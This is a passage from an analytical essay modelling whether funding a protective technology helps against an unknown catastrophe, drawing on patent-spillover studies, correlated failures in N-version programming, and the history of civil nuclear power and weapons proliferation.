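The second form is the original formula with *d* multiplied by *a*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. Since *a* is greater than 1, that multiplier is below 1 whenever *k* is below 1. Speeding up the chosen path therefore improves its odds if *k* is below 1, leaves them unchanged if *k* is 1, and worsens them if *k* is higher. This break-even point doesn't depend on the two starting rates or on the size of the speedup.

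The table shows what happens when the foundation doubles the speed of the chosen path. The last column assumes that the finished technology prevents the loss only 30 per cent of the time, even when it comes first.

| | Chosen path comes first | Average wait for the danger | Eventual loss, if protection works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 33% | 50 years | 90% |
| *k* = −0.5 | 59% | 71 years | 82% |
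| *k* = 0 | 50% | 50 years | 85% |
| *k* = 0.5 | 41% | 35 years | 88% |
| *k* = 1 | 33% | 25 years | 90% |
| *k* = 1.5 | 26% | 18 years | 92% |

At a coupling strength of 0.5, the two paths are far from independent, yet the foundation still keeps about half of the improvement in the odds. The hedge can therefore still help even if the two paths share something. *Dual useness is a ratio*, a forum post about AI safety, makes a similar point about research that makes AI both safer and more powerful. It argues that people try to classify each technique as one or the other when they should compare how much it does of each.

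The money can easily speed up the dangerous path more than the path it was meant for, making *k* greater than 1, if the work they share is a larger part of what remains on the dangerous path. Suppose developing the same component makes up half of the work remaining on the settlement and three quarters of the work remaining on the dangerous technology. The foundation pays to develop that component twice as fast. The settlement now takes 75 per cent of its original time, and the dangerous technology takes 62.5 per cent. The settlement's progress is therefore 1.33 times as fast and the dangerous technology's 1.6 times as fast, which makes *k* about 1.6.

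The foundation could have spent its money on the other half of the settlement's work, which nobody on the dangerous path needs. Doubling the speed of that half would also have made the settlement 1.33 times as fast, but with *k* at zero. So *k* depends on how the funder pushes as well as on which two technologies are involved, and a funder who picks the right component can lower it without knowing much about the danger. (Knowing which components the dangerous path needs is, of course, the part that ignorance makes difficult.)

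### The cost in time

At *k* = 0.5 the chosen path is more likely to win, but the average wait for the danger falls from 50 years to about 35, so people living through the early years face a higher risk.

If the settlement protects perfectly once finished, the chance of losing everything within the next thirty years is about 40 per cent without the push and about 45 per cent with it. The chance is higher with the push because the settlement probably won't exist by then and the danger will have moved closer. The push lowers the chance of loss only over periods longer than about 58 years. Any positive coupling, however small, raises the risk at first, because progress along the dangerous path speeds up immediately, while the settlement gives no protection until it is finished.

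The trade-off is much worse if the settlement protects only 30 per cent of the time. The push then lowers the eventual chance of loss from 90 to about 88 per cent, but raises the chance of loss within thirty years from 43 to 53 per cent. The cumulative chance of loss stays higher with the push than without it for roughly a century and a half. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives in the very long run might still accept this, but most people would first want to know much more about the 2-point reduction.

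Imperfect protection leaves the break-even point at *k* = 1, but it shrinks the benefit without reducing the time lost. It also makes the result sensitive to haste. If building the settlement quickly lowered its reliability from 30 to 24 per cent, the whole gain at *k* = 0.5 would disappear.

In the row for *k* = 1, the odds are the same as before, but the average wait has halved, and that can do harm. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) considers what would happen if every kind of progress moved forward by one year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the better quality of the final years. If the end is itself a product of progress, it also comes a year sooner, and nothing replaces the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that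 keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, but even a small chance of a fixed date can justify advancing general progress. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance is enough. This gives a funder who expects a wonderful future a reason to advance progress, but that reason depends on how good life will be and has nothing to do with protection.

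*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a more optimistic economic argument about the same case. It distinguishes risks that come with each new experiment from risks that last as long as society stays at a dangerous level of technology. For the first kind, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, just as *k* = 1 does here. For the second kind, moving faster shortens the time spent exposed, so speeding everything up evenly lowers the total risk if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough for survival to be possible.

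The foundation is speeding up only some technologies, though, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result doesn't cover that case. They give an example in which it goes badly. The danger in any year is the product of two factors. The first comes from technology and grows as (1 + *t*) raised to some power, where *t* is time. The second comes from safety measures, which improve on their own schedule and divide the danger by (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>. If the power for technology is 0.5, the risks over all future time add up to a finite total and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for good. If somebody speeds up technology alone, so that the power becomes 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

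Something like *k* above 1 can arise even when all research speeds up together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from a newer version of the same paper about a yearly risk that rises faster than the rate of experimentation. Doubling the number of experiments then more than doubles the yearly risk, so each experiment is riskier, perhaps because people have less time to learn from the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive, since people who stand still are also exposed to any dangerous technology they already have.

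### A danger that could be any of several things

So far *k* has been a single number. A funder who can't identify the danger can't know that number, but can list possible dangers, weight each one and guess its *k*.

Suppose every candidate is either unrelated to the chosen path (*k* = 0) or strongly coupled to it (*k* = 1.5), and that all of them would otherwise arrive at the same rate. Doubling the speed of the chosen path gives it a 50 per cent chance of beating an unrelated candidate and a 26 per cent chance of beating a coupled one. If the two kinds have equal weight, the chosen path wins 38 per cent of the time, up from 33 per cent before the doubling. Doubling its speed stops helping only when the coupled candidates have about 70 per cent of the weight.

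This is a problem for lump1, whose assumption of independence amounts to certainty that *k* = 0. Someone who has no idea what the danger is has no grounds for that certainty. They should spread their probability over a range of values, and the average will be above zero unless displacement is common.

But by the same sum, a single frightening story is not enough to reject the hedge. A critic may describe convincingly how research on closed ecosystems could help someone build a weapon, and this adds some weight to the coupled side. To show that the foundation should keep its money, the critic needs to show that most of the plausible dangers are strongly coupled to the research. For a small push, and candidates that would arrive equally fast, the hedge helps only if the weighted average of *k* is below 1.

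The 70 per cent figure assumes that exactly one candidate is real. If several are real, the settlement has to arrive before the first of them. If their rates add up to the same 0.02, the push stops helping once the coupled ones account for about 55 per cent of that total. Less coupling is enough to cancel the benefit when there are many dangers, because the fast ones determine the outcome and the slow, unrelated ones no longer offset them.

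The reason for fearing an unknown danger also affects the weights. If the fear comes from the Great Filter, coupled dangers should get most of the weight, because a danger that universal probably comes with general technical progress. If the fear comes only from the thought that nobody can foresee everything, that reason doesn't apply, and a funder can fairly give more weight to dangers that have little to do with life support.

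But under that milder fear, there is much less to gain. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites an estimate from Ord's *The Precipice* that unforeseen human-made risks have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That is a yearly rate of roughly 0.0003, far below the 0.02 used here. The settlement would then come first about 97 times in 100 without any help. Doubling its speed would raise this to about 98 if *k* were zero and lower it to about 95 if *k* were 1.5. A large push makes sense mainly for people who think the danger is close, who also have the least time to lose.

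Better information about *k* would be worth obtaining. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reaches a related conclusion for AI laboratories, where little is lost by fixing a rule before anyone knows how safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability.

### Correlation is not coupling

Two fields can advance together for decades without either one helping the other. Cheaper computers improved both weather forecasts and animated films, but doubling government spending on forecasting would not in itself have improved the films.

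In the model, general progress of this sort multiplies *s* and *d* by some outside factor. If the factor is the same for both, the odds don't change. Coupling concerns how *d* changes when somebody deliberately raises *s* and leaves everything else alone. A graph of past progress can't show this by itself.

*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) describes one possible outside factor. Quantum computers could simulate large quantum systems, which would speed up research in every field that needs such simulations. The paper argues that this would increase existential risk, given that human-made risk is already too high to live with for long, though it also considers ways the simulations might reduce risk. If these machines arrived, a safe field and a dangerous one could both advance sharply in the same year without either contributing to the other.

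An outside factor can also speed up the two paths by different amounts. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most kinds of research on AI's abilities ten times faster before it does the same for research on AI safety. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. If an outside factor made the dangerous path ten times as fast and the chosen path only twice as fast, the chosen path's chance of coming first would fall from 33 to 9 per cent, with *k* at zero throughout. The funder would have done no harm, and would probably have good reason to push harder.

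An observer could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the foundation's research helps the dangerous path, but a recession cuts that path's other funding in the same year. The two fields would appear to move in opposite directions, and the observer might mistake this for displacement.

To measure coupling, one has to find events that pushed the first field for reasons unrelated to the second, then see what happened to the second. Economists look for such events when they measure spillovers between fields.

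A common cause becomes coupling only when the funder pays for it. A foundation that tries to hasten its settlement by developing faster computers also speeds up everything else that uses computers. If it had spent the same money on growing wheat under lamps, *k* would have been much lower, even though the historical correlation between the two fields would have been just as strong.

### What the model leaves out

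Constant rates are the model's least realistic feature. They imply that a team that has worked for forty years is no closer to finishing than one that has just started. Economists have used the same assumption in models of companies racing for a patent. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticizes those models for giving past research no value.

Assuming a constant rate is defensible for the dangerous technology. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of two firms that risk disaster by advancing their technology, points out that a constant rate fits cases where nobody knows how far the technology can go before disaster strikes, and where having got this far safely doesn't change the odds for the next stretch. That describes an unidentified danger fairly well, but it fits a settlement poorly, because the engineers have a list of things to build and can see how much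 of it remains.

With fixed timetables, the condition on *k* can be much stricter. The foundation described at the start hoped to finish its settlement in fifty years instead of sixty, by making the chosen path 1.2 times as fast. The danger was due in fifty-five. At *k* = 0.5 the danger comes after 50.2 years, and the settlement is finished a little over two months before it. At *k* = 0.6 the danger comes after 49.3 years and the settlement is too late. The break-even point is about 0.52. A value of *k* below 1 still narrows the gap between the two dates, but this doesn't help if the danger still comes before the settlement is finished.

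Some work also can't be hurried. Suppose twenty of the settlement's sixty years are a trial run, in which people must live on recycled air and water long enough to find out what goes wrong. If the foundation doubles the speed of everything else, the settlement takes forty years. If that push also makes the dangerous path 1.41 times as fast, the danger arrives after thirty-nine years, before the settlement is ready. If the foundation could have doubled the speed of the trial run too, the settlement would have been ready in thirty years, almost nine years before the danger. A project with long unavoidable waits gains less from its own funding than a rival without them, so its effective *k* is higher than the amount of shared work would suggest.

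Accumulated knowledge makes early leaks more serious. In the simple model, the dangerous path goes faster only while the push lasts and then returns to its old rate. If knowledge lasts, a discovery that leaks in the first year keeps helping for the rest of the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* gives an extreme case, in which a firm's chance of success depends on its total experience. If two such firms would both lose money by competing to the end, any head start, however small, keeps the second one out. The foundation can't expect its rival to give up when a settlement is ahead, because the rival doesn't know it is in a race.

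People who know they are in a race often speed up when they fall behind. In Doraszelski's example, the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998 to be first to sequence the human genome. The Project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster, though Celera still finished a draft first. In Doraszelski's model, the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. The simple race leaves out this reaction, because *d* responds to the foundation's discoveries but never to its success. If a settlement looked likely to give one country an advantage, other countries might fund their own crash programmes, some of them less careful about what they developed along the way.

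The simple model can include several groups working on the dangerous path. If they work independently and each has a constant rate, *d* can be the sum of their rates. Which group receives the help matters more. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a discovery that helps the firm behind adds no danger until that firm takes the lead. In the simple model, the same discovery would add its full danger immediately.

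Competition can also change how carefully people work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It also changes how likely the technology is to be fatal when it comes, raising the risk on one side of a critical market size and lowering it on the other. The simple race assumes that the dangerous technology is equally dangerous however people reach it. If a push left its developers able to put more resources into safety, even a *k* above 1 might do no harm.

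Of the things this arithmetic omits, the strongest point against the hedge is that a danger might be easier to survive if it came later. In the meantime, people may identify it, build better institutions, or find a defence by accident. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two firms. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily with time. When both firms pause, the threshold catches up. Anything that speeds up the leading firm leaves less time for safety to improve.

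Suppose the world also has a constant yearly chance *c* of finding some other way to avert the danger, whatever the foundation does, and that either this or the settlement would be enough. If *c* is 0.02, the chance of escaping is 60 per cent before the push and about 59 per cent after a push with *k* = 0.5. The push makes the settlement more likely to arrive before the danger does, but it makes the other way less likely to, and the loss slightly outweighs the gain.

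For a small push, the break-even value of *k* therefore drops from 1 to *s* / (*s* + *c*). If the unplanned rescue is as likely in any year as the settlement, *k* has to be below 1/2, and if it is twice as likely, below 1/3. The hedge has to be closer to true independence when the rest of the world is more likely to cope, given time.

McAleese finds the same difficulty when the chosen technology is superintelligent AI. Such an AI might protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies if it came first and did what people wanted. But building it sooner would leave less time to make it safe, and McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk from the AI by about one percentage point. The added risk could equal or exceed the benefit of getting the AI first. The problem is less severe for the settlement, because hurrying it is unlikely to make the settlement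 itself dangerous. But hurrying leaves other people less time to prepare, and the foundation has no way to find out how much they need.

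## How separate fields come to advance together, and how this is measured

Whether the foundation's hedge helps depends on the coupling strength *k*, and guessing *k* requires knowing how progress in one field affects another. Such progress can speed up the other field in at least five ways and slow it down in one.

A *shared enabling technology* is a tool, material or method that both paths need. If the foundation pays a factory to develop cheaper gas sensors for its settlement, the sensors get cheaper for every other buyer too, even if the engineers on the two paths never meet.

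Knowledge also passes between fields, and economists call the benefit one field gains from research in another a *spillover*. Clancy, Heisey and colleagues (2020), in *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*, traced the ideas behind American farming patents and found that more than half came from outside agriculture, though mostly from fields close to it.

A long project also produces useful things before it is finished. The foundation's engineers will have a sealed tank that keeps microbes alive for years long before they have a settlement, and somebody else may want only the tank. *Will We Hit a Wall?*, a paper on the technologies people would need to reproduce a brain in a computer, points out that one slow prerequisite can hold up a whole project, and it may not be obvious which one. If the lack of such a tank is holding up the dangerous technology, even a small overlap between the two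 projects could speed that technology up a lot.

A field that succeeds attracts more money. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that argues for more such funding, cites an estimate that each extra dollar of public research spending brings in 27 cents of private research spending, or about 32 cents in medical research. Investors put that money where they expect a profit, which may not be where the foundation wanted it.

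Fields can advance together because staff change jobs and take their skills with them. Arora and Belenzon, who studied how companies respond to public science, found that people trained at universities help firms innovate, while firms respond little or not at all to abstract advances in knowledge. Much of the knowledge that fields appear to share may therefore spread through staff moving between them. One programme's success can also prompt rivals to start their own.

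Displacement has the opposite effect, and Arora and Belenzon found signs of it too. When universities and public institutes produced inventions, companies wanted to do less research of their own, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with them. If displacement outweighs the other channels combined, *k* is negative.

### Separate teams can fail together

A foundation could not close these channels just by keeping its engineers far away from others. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* (2024) found that a large cluster of inventors in one place makes inventors elsewhere more productive if the same companies have plants in both places, however far apart they are. Even teams with no contact can end up behaving alike, as software engineers found when they tried to rely on separation.

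In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the versions fail independently, any two of them fail together on only one input in a million. That reliability would be attractive for an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, but the calculation holds only if the failures are independent.

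Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at a university in Virginia and another in California the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran the resulting 27 programs on the same million test cases.

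Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same geometry mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. The two universities were on opposite sides of the country, but in a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They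 cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They varied the AI model, the software that ran it and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still greatly reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

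Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that, across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models, voting gave about 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was less than 30 per cent. Variety therefore provided some of the benefit of independence, but in this case less than half.

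The mathematical reason was already known. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Its average over all inputs, *p*, is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input. Now choose two programs separately. On any particular input *x*, they both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)<sup>2</sup>, since neither programmer influenced the other. Averaging this over all inputs gives the overall chance that both fail:

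E[*θ*<sup>2</sup>] = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup>,

where *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of *θ*, a measure of how much the difficulty varies from input to input. Independence would give *p*<sup>2</sup> alone. The two programs fail independently only if every input that actually comes up is equally hard.

The extra term can be far larger than *p*<sup>2</sup>. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 40,000. But two programs written without any copying would both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 400 overall, or 100 times the estimate.

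These experiments measured failures, and nobody measured whether work on one version sped up work on another. No program caused another to fail, so the results show correlation rather than coupling and give no value for *k*. They do show that two groups can't be assumed independent just because they worked separately.

If the settlement's designers trained at the same universities as the people running things on Earth, both groups may overlook the same danger, which would make the settlement a weaker backup. No one could run a million trials to find out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when those failures must be extremely rare.

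### Fields that grow together

Economists have mostly used patents to measure how fast fields advance. The patent office sorts each patent into one or more classes, and each patent cites earlier ones that it builds on. Counting the citations from one class to another gives a rough map of which fields draw on which.

In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million American patents to map how knowledge flows between fields. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field relied on every other field and how long the knowledge took to arrive. They then predicted each field's patents for 1995 to 2004 using only earlier patents in the other fields it relied on.

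One example compares chemical coatings with nuclear and X-ray technology, which had similar patenting rates between 1975 and 1984. Nuclear and X-ray inventors took about a quarter of their outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings inventors took a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemical fields. Over the next decade, patenting grew much more slowly in electrical measuring than in those chemical fields. After 1995, patenting grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

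Across 36 broad fields, the predictions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in how much each field patented. That figure overstates how well the method predicts, because big fields tend to stay big. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field over time, the predictions accounted for 14 per cent of the variation. A 10 per cent rise in predicted patents still went with a rise of about 8.5 per cent in actual patents. Among several hundred narrower classes, the same predicted rise went with an actual rise of 3 to 4 per cent.

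Estimating *k* from this relationship requires assuming that it is causal. Suppose also that the dangerous path gets a quarter of its outside knowledge from the chosen path, which is a heavy dependence. Raising the chosen path's output by 10 per cent would then raise the dangerous path's predicted output by 2.5 per cent and its actual output by about 2 per cent, so *k* would be about 0.2. The figures for narrower classes give 0.1 or a little less, and the foundation could accept coupling as weak as either value.

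But the relationship may not be causal. Cheaper computers, for instance, could have raised patenting in one field first and in its neighbour a few years later. Acemoglu and colleagues used only earlier patents to predict later ones, and they left out a field's influence on itself because its past and future growth often have the same cause. They also checked whether demand from the fields that use a technology could explain the pattern, and found that the fields supplying the knowledge mattered most. These checks make a causal explanation more believable, but they don't prove it, because no chance event had boosted only some of the supplying fields. The researchers say only that the pattern is "consistent with" the idea that inventors build on their neighbours' work.

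Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used a longer record of nearly 10 million American patents, going back to 1836. In their model, a field's growth is the sum of two parts. The first comes from its own research effort. The second is a number *β* multiplied by the average growth of all the fields it cites, itself included, weighted by how much it cites each. They estimated *β* at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten.

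A *β* of 0.94 does not mean that the coupling strength *k* is close to 1, because *β* describes what happens when everything a field relies on speeds up at once, whereas a funder pushes one field. In one published example, *β* is 0.5 and two technologies each draw half their knowledge from the other. Knowledge initially grows by 2.75 per cent a year in the first technology and 4.25 per cent in the second. If the growth of research effort on the first doubles, Pichler and colleagues' equations eventually give growth of 4.25 per cent for the first and 4.75 per cent for the second, so *k* is about 0.26.

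With *β* at 0.94 in the same example, *k* is about 0.86. Progress in one technology helps the other, which in turn helps the first, and a high *β* keeps this loop going. Real fields draw on many others, so the link between any two is usually much weaker than in the example. Still, a foundation that counts only the direct effect of its work could greatly underestimate *k*.

Pichler and colleagues also fitted their model to patents up to 2002 and used it to forecast each year from 2003 to 2017. On average, its error was about 20 percentage points smaller than that of a standard method that looked at each field alone. When they gave the model the neighbouring fields' future growth rates, its advantage rose to 28 points. When they rewired the map at random, the relationship between a field's growth and its neighbours' growth disappeared.

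Fields that cite each other advance together, though the cause could also be the equipment and funders they tend to share.

The connection between fields seems to be getting stronger, since Pichler and colleagues found that neighbouring fields moved together more closely in recent decades. Over a longer period, inventors have also become less likely to duplicate each other's work. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied disputes in which separate inventors claimed the same invention, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone in 1876. These disputes affected up to one in twenty American patents in the nineteenth century, and the rate has since fallen by more than 98 per cent. Both findings would make sense if people increasingly use the same tools to work on different things.

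### General-purpose technologies

The most likely common cause of these patterns is a *general-purpose technology*, which is a technology, like electricity or computers, that people use in many fields. Acemoglu and colleagues still got their result when they dropped any one of their 36 fields, but not when they dropped all the computer and communications fields.

The technologies that most influence other fields can be unexpected. In Pichler and colleagues' model, the class that contributed most to other fields covered medical diagnosis, surgery and identification. In the model, extra research in that class would advance multipurpose hand tools, and circuits that protect equipment in an emergency, more than extra research in those two classes themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues found that prominent fields such as drugs were at the edge of the network, while electrical devices and materials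 handling were closer to the centre.

The foundation can use this even though it cannot identify the danger. If it can choose between a new drug for settlers and a better all-purpose electrical component, the drug is probably safer to fund. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that a field's ten most important suppliers of knowledge strongly predicted its patents, and that the connection weakened beyond those ten. Most pairs of fields may therefore have little direct effect on each other.

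### Money that arrived by accident

When one field receives extra money by chance, researchers can test whether progress in that field speeds up progress in others. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) does this using grants that the US Department of Energy gives to small firms. The department publishes a list of technologies it wants invented, and firms apply to develop them. Some states then add 25 to 100 per cent to the winners' grants without a second competition. Two technologies could therefore receive the same federal funding, but one could get more money in total because its firms happened to be in a generous state.

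This identifies a causal effect, provided that states didn't adopt their policies in response to something already happening in those technologies. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes an earlier version of the study, says that states mostly wanted to support young companies in general.

Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each grant topic with the wording of patents in about 10,000 classes. This let them count all new patents in related classes, whether or not the inventor cited the grant. An extra million dollars in grants led to 2.94 extra patents, of which the grant recipients produced only 0.75 (Myers 2023, *The Economics of Science*). Others therefore produced about three patents for every one by a recipient.

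Of the 2.94 patents, 1.10 were in the classes that matched the grant topic most closely, 1.17 were in classes with a medium match, and 0.67 were in classes with a low match. So 63 per cent of the new patents were outside the areas the department was most clearly aiming at. Following citations alone would have missed about half of the spillovers, which suggests that citation maps make fields look more separate than they are.

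Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) found something similar in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds applications by rank rather than raw score, and quirks in this system give some research areas more money than others for no scientific reason. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. Myers reports that half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH meant to fund, and that companies that patented more in one area did not patent less in others.

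A foundation should take these results seriously because they show that money given for one purpose causes inventions elsewhere, but they don't show that *k* is high. The 1.84 patents outside the closest match may be spread over many classes, and only those that help the dangerous path count against the hedge. We also don't know how many patents those fields would have produced anyway, which matters because two extra patents could matter a lot in a tiny field but make no difference to computing.

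Evidence from accidental funding also shows displacement. In the National Academies appendix, each patent by a grant recipient was associated with 1.2 to 2.8 more patents in the same state but outside the recipient's city. It was also associated with 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents in other states, perhaps because competitors pulled back. The overall effect on other inventors was still positive.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found a similar balance among American firms between 1980 and 2001. One firm's research helped firms with similar technology and hurt those selling similar products, and Myers describes the benefit as much larger. They used differences in state tax credits for research as the push. These credits are not ideal for this because they mostly draw research away from other states, as Wilson had already found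 in 2009 and Myers also notes.

The kind of research may also matter. Davison found that firms patented more when they could draw on more of other companies' research on new products, but less when they could draw on more of other companies' research on production processes. If that holds between fields, a foundation could lower *k* by paying for better ways to make its equipment rather than for new equipment. But these results are about firms, and the foundation cares about two whole lines of technology.

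### What patents miss

Patents leave out most secret work, which is a serious gap when the feared danger is a weapon. ITIF (2024) summarizes a study by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who found that American defence research had no significant effect on the productivity of the wider economy. They attribute this to defence inventions often being slow to reach the public. The result could mean that military and civilian fields are only weakly coupled, or that the effect takes longer to appear than the study could detect. In either case, knowledge might still flow from open research into secret programmes without appearing in the patent record.

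Patent counts also don't measure harm. An inventor can get one patent for a better lock and another for a better way to pick it, and both count the same. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, want future evaluations of such grants to examine what gets invented as well as who invents it. What gets invented is the more important question for the foundation, and the existing studies cannot answer it. The extra inventions outside the targeted areas may include some that made people safer and others that put them in danger.

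Patent counts also don't measure speed. Inventors can file twice as many patents without getting any closer to a working machine, and one unpatented discovery could save them ten years. Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether large leaps spread through the network the way ordinary inventions do. Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of technologies, so their model cannot include an entirely new one. If the danger comes from a technology nobody has thought of yet, that technology has no patents, citations or patent class.

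## Shared materials and equipment: nuclear power and space rockets

Nuclear energy shows the link between a safe technology and a dangerous one more directly than patents can. Since the 1950s governments have spread reactors around the world for research and electricity while trying not to spread bombs. Historians mostly know which countries went on to seek a bomb, and often where the material came from. Civil nuclear energy is the chosen path, and the spread of nuclear weapons is the dangerous one. The case can test whether the two paths are independent, but not whether a hedge works, because nobody promoted power stations as protection against an unknown catastrophe. Independence also matters for lump1's space probes, which would need advanced reactors and rockets.

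### Where the two kinds of programme overlap

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, uranium with an increased share of the isotope (variety of atom) that splits easily. That isotope makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, usually 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium in reactor fuel, and about 90 per cent of the uranium in a typical uranium bomb. The same type of plant can make both fuel and bomb material. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, the other material for bombs. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it, and a country may want such a plant simply because reprocessing can reduce waste and supply new fuel. Power and weapons programmes also employ physicists, chemists and engineers with much the same training.

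Other parts of nuclear power and weapons programs, such as turbines, power lines and warhead designs, overlap much less. A country that buys its fuel ready-made and never reprocesses it can run reactors for decades without owning an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant, the two that matter most for weapons.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) describes two further links between nuclear power and nuclear weapons that don't depend on equipment. A nuclear energy agency may lobby for a bomb to gain money or prestige. A government can also use a power programme as an excuse to buy a plant that it wants for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, makes this excuse easier to use because it guarantees members' right to peaceful nuclear technology.

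As early as 1946, an American government committee concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy needed "the same industry and same technology". At first, military programs helped nuclear power more than the reverse. The wartime bomb project built the first large reactors and enrichment plants, and reactors for American submarines became the model for most of today's power stations. Britain's Calder Hall began supplying electricity in 1956, but in its early years it mainly made plutonium for bombs.

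### From Atoms for Peace to India's test

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs, so American secrecy had not kept the technology within the United States. Under the program, called "Atoms for Peace", the United States offered other countries reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise to use them peacefully. The program led to the founding in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it.

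India was an early beneficiary. In 1955 Canada agreed to build it a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load of uranium, and the United States also supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The agreement gave no outsider the right to inspect, and the IAEA didn't exist yet. More than a thousand Indian scientists also trained in the United States over the next two decades.

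CIRUS started up in 1960. By the mid-1960s India had a reprocessing plant that used a method the United States had made public. On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists used plutonium from CIRUS to set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. This position had some basis, since the promise did not mention explosions and both superpowers had been exploring the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours.

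India would probably have built a bomb without Canada's help, but later, because it had good physicists, its own uranium and, after China's first test in 1964, a strong motive. Indian engineers designed a larger reactor of their own in the 1970s, but it did not start until 1985. If that is a fair guide, CIRUS may have saved India about a decade. Nineteen years passed between the agreement with Canada and India's test, which fits the earlier point that long projects leave plenty of time for leaks to matter.

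Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India, and Canada and the United States threatened to withhold technology from countries that had not ratified the treaty. The main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales. From 1978 the United States would sell only to countries that accepted inspections at all of their nuclear sites, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. The new conditions also hurt nuclear power, the chosen technology. India's power stations relied on Canadian designs, and its power programme was long delayed after the Canadians left.

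### The centrifuge designs

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in January 1972, after losing a war with India. It first hoped to use plutonium and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The French withdrew in 1978 under American pressure, but by then Pakistan had another way to make a bomb.

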